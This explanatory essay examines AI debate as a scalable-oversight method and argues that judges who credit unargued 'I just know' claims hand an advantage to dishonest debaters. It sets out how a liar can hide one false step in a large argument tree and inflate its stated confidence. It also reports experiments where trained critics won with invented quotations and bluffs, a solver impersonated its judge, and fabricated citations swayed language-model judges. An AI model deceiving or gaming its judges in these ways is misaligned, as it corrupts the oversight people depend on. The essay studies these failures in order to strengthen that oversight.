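# Unargued intuitive claims in AI debate and why accepting them helps dishonest debaters

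## What is AI debate, and what is an unargued intuitive claim?

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one argued better, and training rewards the winner. Debate is one response to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can keep giving AI systems accurate feedback when the systems' work is too long or difficult for a person to check. For example, a reviewer can tell whether a ten-line program works by reading it, but can mostly judge only whether a change to thousands of lines looks right. Training on that judgment rewards work that looks right, even if it is wrong.

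*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a game. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be instructed, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so a debater benefits from exposing an error in its opponent's case. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. The debates are used to train the model, and afterwards a user can ask it for its answer without running a debate.

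The rules don't require either debater to take the false side, and Irving and colleagues hope that training ends with both debaters telling the truth as convincingly as they can. In experiments, though, researchers usually assign the right answer to one side and a wrong answer to the other. They therefore commonly refer to an honest debater, which defends the answer it believes is true, and a dishonest debater, which defends an answer it believes is false. The judge does not know which debater is honest.

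The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question. They expect it to be true because a debate can narrow a large dispute to a small one.

### How a dispute narrows to one fact

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from software in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater has written a large change to a program, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then picks one step, a call to an outside library, and claims that the library does not behave as the first debater says. The first debater cites the library's documentation. The reviewer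 answers that the production system runs a version that differs from that documentation. The judge then looks up the version, which is quick and doesn't require understanding the rest of the code.

The full case for the author's code would be an argument tree, in which a claim breaks down into subclaims, which break down again until they are small enough for the judge to decide directly. The claims at the bottom are the leaves. A debate shows only one path through the tree, from the top claim to one leaf, and the debaters choose that path.

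One path is enough if a claim is true whenever all of its subclaims are true, and the opponent can always tell which subclaim is false. If the claim is false, at least one subclaim is false, and the same holds for that subclaim, and so on down, so the opponent can lead the liar to a false leaf. If the top claim and everything beneath it are true, there is no false leaf to reach. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number, and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for one of the halves is wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half again. For a range of about a billion numbers, some thirty splits leave a single number, and the judge only needs to test whether it is prime.

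*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, uses a version small enough to follow by hand. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When pressed, it claims there are five up to 10, when there are four, and then that there are two between 5 and 10, when the only one is 7. The judge decides the whole debate on that last, narrow claim.

### Checkable leaves, not sincerity

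This reasoning does not depend on whether a debater means what it says. If the code reviewer had sincerely misremembered the library version, it would have lost at the same step as a liar. Sincerity also does not help a debater when there is no leaf to check. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. Even if one debater saw the coin and is telling the truth, the judge has only two opposite statements to go on.

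"AI safety via debate" reports one machine experiment, which used only evidence the judge could check. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and each claimed it was a particular digit. They then took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. They could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's value. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. This is a toy experiment, and the debaters could make no bare assertions beyond their opening labels, so it shows what debate can do when the judge can check nearly everything the debaters say.

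A judge can reasonably believe a claim that nobody has checked if the opponent could have checked it. Irving and colleagues also built a game for human players, in which two debaters describe a photograph of a cat or a dog to a judge who cannot see it, and each may reveal one pixel during the whole game. Suppose a debater says that a certain pixel is green. If that is a lie, the opponent can reveal the pixel and win, so an opponent who leaves it hidden has in effect conceded the point. Judges accept most statements in a good debate because the opponent could have challenged them and didn't. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a transcript need not be convincing by itself, but is convincing to a reader who assumes that the unchallenged answers were right. That assumption is reasonable only when a challenge could have exposed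 a false answer.

A judge's errors can also do more harm than is first apparent. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models training by debate as a long series of rounds in which the debaters must learn the correct answers with the judge's verdicts as their only feedback. For some problems, the debaters need make no more than *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but make at least on the order of *d* times *k* mistakes if *k* verdicts are wrong. A judge who is occasionally won over by an empty claim may therefore do damage well beyond those debates.

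### Soundness, completeness and limited computing power

A set of debate rules should be sound, meaning that false answers do not win, and complete, meaning that true answers can win. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) states both properties in terms of what an honest player can achieve. Completeness requires that the defender of a correct claim can win by arguing honestly, whatever the opponent does. Soundness requires that an honest opponent can defeat an incorrect claim with overwhelming probability, whatever the defender does. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a judge can be perfectly sound by rejecting every claim or perfectly complete by accepting every claim.

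The 2018 paper contains a proof that debate can have both for PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. In the proof, the judge has modest computing power and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The debaters can therefore search any argument tree to the bottom, so they always know which branch is false.

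Real debaters can do only a limited amount of computation when looking for an argument or a flaw in one, and they retain only some of the material they learned from. For example, RSA-2048 is a published number that is the product of two very large primes. Quick tests prove that it has factors but can't find them, so a debater can know that the factors exist without being able to name one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore want a protocol to let the honest side win with effort comparable to its opponent's, not just in principle.

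This limit matters most here because a limited debater may be right, and have good reason to think so, but still have no argument to give. On the problems the proof covers, an unlimited debater would never have to ask for trust, because it could work out any argument that exists.

### The unargued claim and its varieties

An unargued claim is a statement that a debater asks the judge to accept without giving a reason the judge can check, even when challenged. Barnes gave an example from physics on AXRP. One debater says it just knows that a problem will work out better using conservation of energy than using the separate forces. It has no logical argument for this, but says it has tried many problems and conservation of energy happened to work. The other debater replies that it has also tried many problems, and forces worked better.

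The first speech may rest on an intuition, a judgement that comes from learned patterns and that the debater cannot justify step by step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by learning and generalising from data. Debate is designed to verify the first kind of knowledge. They do not divide unargued claims much further, but four cases need to be treated separately because they differ in what a judge could ever see.

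Sometimes an argument for the claim exists, but the debater has skipped it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 paper, described this as the ordinary way of thinking for people and models alike: they reach an answer through heuristics and explain it afterwards, when someone asks. Barnes and Christiano point out that a debater that reached its conclusion by an instinctive shortcut must either justify the shortcut to the judge or write out the long argument it replaced. That may take a lot of work, and the reconstructed argument may look nothing like the thinking that produced the answer. Still, with enough effort the debater could turn such an intuition into a tree with leaves.

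The energy-or-forces intuition may not be recoverable in this way, because it rests only on many past examples. In principle, the debater could still break it into a tree by stating how often its heuristic succeeded on each half of its training data and inviting a challenge to either figure, much as Alice does with her primes. Barnes regards this as unworkable, since a model keeps the heuristic but not the record of examples behind it. Her team had already met a milder form of this problem when they dropped a physics question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, because videos showed plainly what happens but none of the debaters could find a compelling explanation of why. That case was milder because a judge can at least watch a video, which isn't possible with a model's past experience.

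Intuitions of this sort could make up a large part of what a capable system has learned. Lechner and colleagues argue that the advantage of AI over people probably lies less in raw computation than in facts about the world that it has learned and people have not. They think no machine is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest computational problems efficiently. When a system appears to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. If this is right, an oversight method that handles only step-by-step reasoning leaves out much of what makes the system useful.

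An honest debater, in the sense used here, defends what it believes, so its intuitions can be sincere and still false. Barnes, making a different point, describes an image classifier whose training pictures of huskies all had snow in the background. When shown a husky on grass, it may classify the dog as something else. A debater with the same flaw would report its judgement in good faith, and could truthfully add that the judgement had a good record on everything it had seen.

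The last case is the bluff, an unargued claim that the debater does not believe. The reply that forces worked better may be a bluff. Bluffing is most useful to the dishonest debater, which has no sound argument for its answer. But a debater with the right answer and a weak case also has a motive to bluff, because the reward goes to whoever wins.

### The hunch that something is wrong somewhere

Some unargued claims are about the opponent's argument rather than the subject of the debate. For example, a debater might assert that the argument contains a flaw but admit that it can't say where the flaw is.

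Barnes and colleagues encountered this in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, with Barnes playing both sides. She was sure that the distances had to be equal if one ignores friction, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she made an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. The argument seemed to show that one pipe squirts farther, and she was fairly sure it was wrong but could not find the mistake. The judge might have preferred the perpetual-motion argument, but would have had to weigh two large arguments against each other. The team wanted judges to decide small claims, because only that seemed likely to work in fields the judge does not understand.

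A debater can have very good reasons for such a hunch. In a deliberately simple example from Barnes and Christiano, a liar claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, and splits the claim into two halves, that there are none below some number *X* and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that one half is false, but if it could reliably tell which one at every such split, it could factor the number. It can therefore say only that there is an error somewhere in the two halves, and the liar can say the same about the honest debater's proof that factors exist. The liar can also reply, as Irving described to 80,000 Hours, that an opponent who knew of a flaw would be able to point it out. Barnes and Christiano call an argument that puts an honest opponent in this position an obfuscated argument.

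The 2018 paper makes nearly the same point when it discusses letting each debater read the other's internal computations. Intentional lies would then become "trivial to discover if not to refute". The opponent would know about the lie, but the judge would have only the opponent's word for it.

A judge who rejects every unargued claim will reject true answers along with bluffs, which reduces completeness, but crediting every such claim gives up soundness. The practical question is which unargued claims the judge may credit, and on what terms, when recoverable intuitions, intuitions from experience, honest mistakes, bluffs and hunches about hidden flaws can all be worded the same way.

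## Why does accepting "I just know this" help the dishonest debater?

Suppose a debater tells the judge "I just know that my answer is right" and offers nothing more. Either debater can say this just as easily, and the judge cannot check it. Training rewards each debater only for the verdict, so each will say whatever makes a favourable verdict more likely. It follows from these three premises by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, that the claim should not change the judge's belief about which debater is right. The literature on debate mostly mentions this consequence in passing.

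Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The judge starts with some odds that answer A is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if A is true than if A is false. Here the evidence is that the debater defending A says "I just know A". If A is true, the speaker is the honest debater, who says the sentence with some probability *h*. If A is false, the speaker is the dishonest debater, who says it with probability *d*. So:

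odds of A after the claim = odds of A before the claim × *h*/*d*

If hearing the sentence makes the judge more confident in A, the sentence helps whoever says it, so both kinds of debater say it every time. Then *h* and *d* both equal 1, and the judge had no reason to become more confident. A judge who expects this doesn't change the odds. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral. It is equally likely whatever the truth is, so it doesn't change anyone's belief, regardless of what they believed before.

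The honest debater gains nothing by saying "I just know this" only when it really has an intuition. Suppose it has one in 60% of debates, while the liar says the sentence every time. The likelihood ratio of honest to dishonest is then 0.6, so the sentence counts slightly against the speaker. If only one side says it, that side must be the liar. A liar trained against a judge who had noticed this would learn to omit the sentence in 40% of debates, which would return the ratio to 1.

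### One adviser and two debaters

Hunches can be good evidence when the speaker has no stake in the answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers that look equally likely, and an adviser's hunches are right 90% of the time. The adviser is nine times as likely to name an answer if it is true as if it is false, so a judge who hears "I just know it's A" should give A a 90% probability, even though the adviser can't explain the hunch.

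Now suppose two debaters take the adviser's place. Each defends one of the answers, and each says that it just knows and that its hunches are right 90% of the time. A judge who believes both multiplies the odds by 9 for one claim and divides them by 9 for the other, which leaves the probability of the true answer at 50%. This happens even if the honest debater's figure is accurate, because the dishonest debater claims the same figure.

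Two equal and opposite claims don't help the liar either. If checkable arguments had already made the truth 80% likely, it would stay at 80%. The liar gains when the judge weighs each claim by the debater's stated confidence, because a liar can state any figure. Suppose the honest debater reports its true confidence of 90% and the liar reports 99%. The judge counts the honest claim as odds of 9 to 1 for the truth and the liar's claim as 99 to 1 against it. Together they shift the odds 11 to 1 against the truth, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 8%. If the arguments alone had made the truth 80% likely, or 4 to 1, the odds become 4 to 11 and the probability falls to about 27%. The claims have then led the judge to the wrong answer in a debate that the arguments alone would have settled correctly.

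The honest debater could restore the balance by also saying 99%, but it would then be misreporting its own confidence. The liar can then say 99.9%, which puts the odds at about 10 to 1 in its favour again. Each extra nine multiplies the odds by roughly ten, so training would push both debaters towards the highest figure the judge will believe, and the figures would no longer be informative.

Barnes and Christiano found that rewarding debaters for winning encourages them to overstate their confidence, even about claims that the debate can settle. A dishonest debater who says 99.99% when the honest figure is 98% looks better than an honest one in the 98% of cases where the claim turns out true. They proposed scoring the stated probabilities instead, which requires that something eventually settles the claim.

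Even without inflated figures, letting a bare assertion stand in for an argument helps the dishonest debater most, because it has no sound argument to give. Accepting such assertions would probably also affect training, since a debater that wins as often by asserting as by arguing has little reason to learn to find good arguments. The 80% that the judge started with in the example above might therefore not last.

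### One accepted leaf

In an argument tree, the liar doesn't need inflated percentages, because it is enough for the judge to accept one false leaf. In the earlier example of the primes up to 20, the liar lost once the judge could check its claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10. If the judge instead accepts "I just know there are two", the liar's false totals up to 10 and up to 20 both follow without any other false leaf.

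A dishonest debater can use an unargued intuition to support any false conclusion. It states a fact that the judge can easily confirm, such as that 7 is prime, and then claims that if 7 is prime, its conclusion is true. If the judge confirms the fact and accepts the "if" claim as an intuition, the conclusion follows by valid reasoning.

A judge would probably notice something so crude, but a liar can hide the step in a much larger tree. Barnes and Christiano describe how to do this in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. The liar then splits both claims the same way, using new statements, and repeats. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, and exactly one of them is false.

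Barnes and Christiano use the recipe to show how well a liar can hide a flaw, but it also shows how little trust a liar needs. A judge could check 1,023 leaves, find them all true, accept the last one on the debater's word, and be wrong about F. Accepting only a few intuitions per debate therefore doesn't protect the judge if the debater chooses which ones. The liar can also attack a true conclusion by asking the judge to accept, without argument, that one step of the honest debater's tree is wrong. That objection has no leaf beneath it for the honest debater to attack.

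### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

Economists have studied a closely related problem since the early 1980s, with biased advisers in place of debaters. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) divides most of the theory into two approaches. In models of verifiable disclosure, advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. In models of cheap talk, advisers can send any message without penalty, and nobody can verify it. "I just know" is cheap talk, while a leaf that the judge can check is closer to verifiable disclosure.

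Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a single adviser can convey by cheap talk. The adviser divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in. The closer the adviser's preferences are to the listener's, the more the listener can learn.

A small example shows why. A listener has to guess a hidden number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser knows the number and wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. If the listener believed exact figures, the adviser would always add 0.1. The adviser can credibly say only whether the number is below or above 0.3. The listener's best guesses are then 0.15 and 0.65. If the number is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants a guess of 0.4, which is halfway between those two, so neither message is better. Below 0.3 the adviser prefers the lower guess, and above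 it the higher one, so the adviser tells the truth. For a bias of *b*, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2*b*. It reaches zero when the bias is 1/4, and from there on nothing the adviser says is informative.

A debater is more biased than any adviser in this example, because it wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) examines whether adding a second adviser helps when both know the truth and speak in turn. If their biases are opposed, the listener generally does better by consulting both than by consulting one. The pair can even reveal the truth exactly over part of the range when each adviser alone would have revealed nothing. But if both advisers' biases are too large, the listener learns nothing from them, separately or together. Krishna and Morgan call such advisers extremists, and two debaters that care only about the verdict are extremists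 in this sense.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) analyses a version closer to debate, in which the listener chooses between two actions, much as a judge chooses between two answers. Each adviser favours one action unless the facts are sufficiently against it, and the point at which the adviser switches is its threshold. The adviser's preferred action depends only on which side of the threshold the facts are on, so the adviser can convey at most which side that is.

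In the most natural informative outcome, each adviser recommends the action it prefers. The listener learns something useful when they agree, but when they disagree learns only that the facts are between the two thresholds. Larger biases push the thresholds apart and make disagreement more common. Debaters with assigned answers disagree whatever the facts are, so the judge learns nothing from their disagreement, which is the same result as the likelihood ratio of 1.

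Verifiable disclosure leads to almost the opposite result. In one of Milgrom's models, a salesman can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. A buyer who can tell that something is missing assumes the worst about it. The salesman therefore does better to reveal even mediocre data, and ends up disclosing everything relevant to the purchase.

This requires a suspicious buyer who knows what the salesman could have revealed. A judge in a debate may not know that. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce the decision maker's need for such knowledge and sophistication. Sanesi and Vaccari prove a strong form of this for two opposed advisers who can each produce proof of the facts. Whenever the facts favour one adviser's action, that adviser can prove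 it, so the listener chooses correctly in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing theirs alone. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) has a related result for senders who choose experiments instead of words. In every equilibrium, each sender gets what it would have got if the truth had been fully revealed.

Because the debaters have opposed interests, each wants to produce evidence that hurts the other, which helps the judge. But neither wants to assert anything that hurts its own side, so the judge has reason to disregard them when they can only assert. These models are much simpler than a real debate, and their advisers can easily find the proof they need. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, suggests both kinds of model as tools for studying debate, and lists the assumptions under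 which debate protocols fail as an open question.

### When the debaters know different things

The argument so far assumes that the debaters know the same things. This is reasonable for two copies of one model, which have the same training and so the same intuitions. Two different models might each know something the other does not, so a judge would gain from hearing both. If each model's hunches are right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a judge who starts at even odds should move to 81 to 1 when the models agree. When two copies agree, the judge should move only to 9 to 1, because the second hunch repeats the first.

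A debater that has to defend answer A does best to say it just knows A, whether or not its private hunch favours A, so the claim doesn't reveal the hunch to the judge. Differences in what the debaters know help the judge only if something makes what each debater says depend on what it knows.

If debaters choose their own answers, as in the original 2018 proposal, the judge might learn something from their choices. A debater that expects true answers to be easier to defend will choose the answer its hunch favours. But true answers are easier to defend only to the extent that the judge relies on arguments that can be checked. If debaters can win with claims they don't argue for, they do better to choose whichever answer the judge already finds plausible.

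More debaters might help in theory. Sanesi and Vaccari show that with three or more advisers who all know the truth and lose something by misreporting it, there is an equilibrium in which they all tell the truth. The listener believes whatever all but one of them say, so a lone liar cannot change the decision. They do not show that this is the only equilibrium, or that it holds if several advisers lie together. Copies of a single model could be unusually good at lying together, since each can predict what the others will say.

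### When lying has a cost

The premise that both debaters lose the same amount by saying "I just know this" is also questionable. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, studied two opposed advisers who incur a penalty for misreporting, which grows with the size of the lie. In cheap talk, where lying has no such penalty, there is always an equilibrium in which the advisers babble and the listener ignores them. That equilibrium doesn't exist when lying is penalized. Sanesi and Vaccari explain that an adviser whom the listener ignores tells the truth, because lying would bring a penalty and no benefit, and the listener then has a reason to pay attention.

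Even so, some lying occurs in every equilibrium of Vaccari's model. In the equilibria Vaccari considers plausible, the listener learns the truth only some of the time. The listener is more likely to learn it when one option is much better than the other, and if the difference is large enough, both advisers always tell the truth. A cost of lying therefore makes bare statements partly informative, and how informative they are depends on the size of that cost relative to what the liar stands to gain.

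In a debate, a disincentive to lie would have to be large to work. Suppose a win is worth one point and saying "I just know" raises a liar's chance of winning by 40 percentage points. Any disincentive worth less than 0.4 points still leaves the liar better off saying it. A model might begin training with some reluctance to lie, but every debate it wins by lying would tend to weaken that reluctance.

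AISI points out that AI debate differs from most of the economics discussed here because training can change what an AI system wants, while economists usually take an adviser's preferences as given. Trainers could therefore try to penalise lies. But they would need to know which unargued claims are lies, and the problem arises because the judge can't tell.

### Paying debaters to concede

A judge has more reason to believe an unargued statement that hurts the speaker's own side, such as an admission that the opponent is right. But debaters have no reason to make such statements when only the verdict counts. Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes payoffs that would give them a reason to do so.

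In Demski's version, the judge assesses each statement as it is made, assuming that nobody will refute it. A player earns 1 point for an apparently decisive objection to the previous statement and 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing. A player whose statement the opponent apparently refutes loses 2 points. The scores add up over the debate. In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill, and one AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The first gains 1 point, and the second loses 2 and then concedes.

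This works only if the penalty is larger than the reward. Let *e* be the probability that the opponent exposes a bluff. With Demski's payoffs, a bluff that convinces the judge is worth 1 − 2*e* on average and conceding is worth 0, so conceding is better when *e* is above one half. If the penalty were only 1 point, the bluff would be worth 1 − *e*, which is positive unless exposure is certain, so a losing debater would always try one more lie in the hope of having the last word.

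Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. A claim backed only by intuition contains no reasoning that a defeater could show to be wrong. The opponent can reply "I just know the opposite", but this works equally well against a sincere intuition and a bluff.

Different numbers would not help, because they can increase the penalty for a refuted bluff but cannot make the bluff easier to refute. Suppose that a claim earns *g* points for being convincing and loses *l* points if it is then refuted. Sincere intuitions are worth stating only if their chance of being refuted is below *g*/*l*, and bluffs are not worth trying only if their chance is above *g*/*l*. If opponents refute 80% of bluffs and 10% of sincere claims, Demski's ratio of one half separates them well, because a bluff loses 0.6 points on average and a sincere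 claim gains 0.8. If opponents refute both equally often, no ratio can separate them.

Rohin Shah made a more general form of this point in the discussion below the essay. If every argument has a defeater, even honest ones, then no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing the players can observe distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski agreed that this holds for sufficiently capable players, but thought that honest defeaters might still be easier to find during training. That may be true of arguments, but it doesn't help with bare claims, because a debater can say "I just know" without searching for anything.

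The payoffs also make concessions less trustworthy. A player that expects an unfair refutation does best to concede immediately and avoid losing 2 points, even if its opponent has just lied, so the opponent can lie safely. Demski's essay also quotes Vojtech Kovarik's worry that departing from fully opposed payoffs may discourage debaters from pointing out flaws. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain, and raising it would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the debater will keep quiet. In reply to Shah, Demski eventually conceded that the claimed benefit of the payoffs needs "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall".

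Demski never meant the scheme to admit bare claims. If a player states an answer without arguing for it, Demski would let the other player object to the missing argument and collect the points. This applies to true answers too. In one of Demski's examples, Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, but no evidence of it survives, so a debater that said "fish" would be right and could still lose the points.

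## Do real judges reward confident claims that have no support?

A judge who applied Bayes' rule would give no weight to a debater's bare "I just know this", but experiments suggest that many human and language-model judges give weight to confident delivery and invented support. Strong language models mostly resist an assertive tone on factual questions but do much worse when a false answer comes with made-up citations.

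None of these experiments tests exactly the case where a debater states a claim, can't give a reason when challenged, and faces an opponent who says the opposite. The closest ones keep an answer's content fixed and change only how sure it sounds. The others mix confidence with length, invented reasons or other rhetoric. Their results suggest that judges reward unsupported claims, but these results can't show how much.

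### What critics learn in training

In 2026 two groups trained language models to debate mathematics problems. In each study, a solver wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these studies and describes the other, by Wells and colleagues. In the Wells study the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. The model in that study could solve most of its problems before training, whereas Kenton and colleagues used harder problems.

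The researchers trained a single model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play both solver and critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Debate helped overall. When the researchers trained the solver alone on the judge's verdicts (RLAIF), it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and direct training.

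The critic also won with false claims. When the researchers tried a weakened judge, which had no hidden reasoning and fewer than fifty words for its response, the critic relied mainly on what Kenton and colleagues call "audacious bluffs". It made up quotations or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters, and this easily swayed the judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes a critic that demanded a verdict against the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". This claim is close to the unargued hunch that something is wrong somewhere, and a critic can make it about any solution, even a correct one.

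The critic's default instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding brought it no reward.

These observations come from reading transcripts, partly with automated help, and nobody counted how many verdicts the bluffs won. Length also affected the verdicts. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

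Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable. The judge focused more on the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it was with the standard judge and no reply. A solver can answer an invented quotation by pointing to what it actually wrote, but it has no similar evidence to use against a claimed intuition.

Bluffing may also harm the solver's training less than it harms the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. In one run, the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge accepted them, yet the solver improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. This may be because bluffing against every solution lowers all the rewards but still leaves correct solutions with higher rewards than incorrect ones.

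Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because users will only see the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This reasoning would not apply to a solver that learned to put unsupported claims in its answer.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy. A debater can therefore identify the right answer and still struggle to convince a weaker judge.

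### Changing only how sure an answer sounds

The cleanest tests change how confident an answer sounds without changing its content. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this by adding phrases of certainty, such as "very confidently", and phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". In one test, five language models had to pick the correct answer from each of 823 pairs.

GPT-4o chose the correct answer 93.3% of the time when both answers were worded plainly. Its accuracy fell to 90.3% when the correct answer was worded with doubt and the wrong one with certainty. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 77.0% to 52.2%, which is close to chance.

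Emphasizing certainty did not itself help the wrong answer. When the correct answer expressed doubt and the wrong one was stated plainly, the two judges did even worse, at 88.3% and 46.8%. Most of the judges preferred plain statements to emphatic ones and liked doubtful ones least. This evidence suggests that dishonest debaters gain little by being emphatic, but that admitting doubt puts honest debaters at a disadvantage.

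The penalty for expressing doubt can outweigh a difference in quality. With Llama 3 70B as judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, those answers won only 22.8% of the time.

The judges in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to wording. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three newer models. For 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, they rewrote the wrong answers to sound definitive and the right ones to sound tentative. In a second test, they left the right answers plain and added fabricated citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong ones. They also tried warning the judge about each trick.

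| Judge | Correct despite assertive wording | With a warning | Correct despite fabricated citations | With a warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Assertive wording did little damage here, but fabricated citations reduced Gemma's accuracy to chance. A dishonest debater would therefore probably gain much more from saying "a 2025 study at MIT showed this" than "I just know this". The first claim seems checkable, although the judge in this test had no way to check it.

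Yin and colleagues did not report accuracy for the same answers in their original wording, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with tone. These judges may also have already known many of the answers, in which case they didn't need to rely on what anyone told them.

Asking a judge to review its own verdict worked less well against fabricated citations than warning it beforehand. Of the 106 verdicts that Claude initially got wrong in this test, self-review corrected 28 and an advance warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, Claude's review identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased.

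The effect of confidence also depended on the judge's instructions in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which made one of two answers more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, this shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift was at most 2 points with the most resistant prompting method and 8 to 14 points with the most susceptible one.

The effect of stating confidence as a percentage is harder to study because confident debaters may also argue better. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two language models debated questions about cause and effect and reported their confidence. Each was more likely to adopt its opponent's answer when the opponent was more confident, but the researchers could not tell whether the models were responding to the number or to a more compelling argument.

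The models also never reported confidence below 60%, and when they kept their answer after criticism, they did not lower their confidence. The experiment is therefore consistent with the worry that inflated percentages win debates, but it doesn't establish it.

### When a confident falsehood beats a plain truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, measured how often a confident false answer wins. One copy of a model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral terms. A second copy defended a false answer forcefully, without expressing doubt, and a third judged between them. Each side spoke once and could not reply. The experiment used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards.

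The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence:

weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

Suppose a judge decides four debates, getting one wrong with confidence 0.9 and three right with confidence 0.7 each. The plain error rate is 25%, but the confidence-weighted error rate is 0.9/3.0, or 30%, because the judge was more confident in its mistake than in its correct verdicts.

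False answers won often enough for Agarwal and Khanna to conclude that even small models can persuade a judge to reject the true answer, often with high confidence. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were limited to about 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers omit details the judge needs, while longer ones leave more room for rhetoric.

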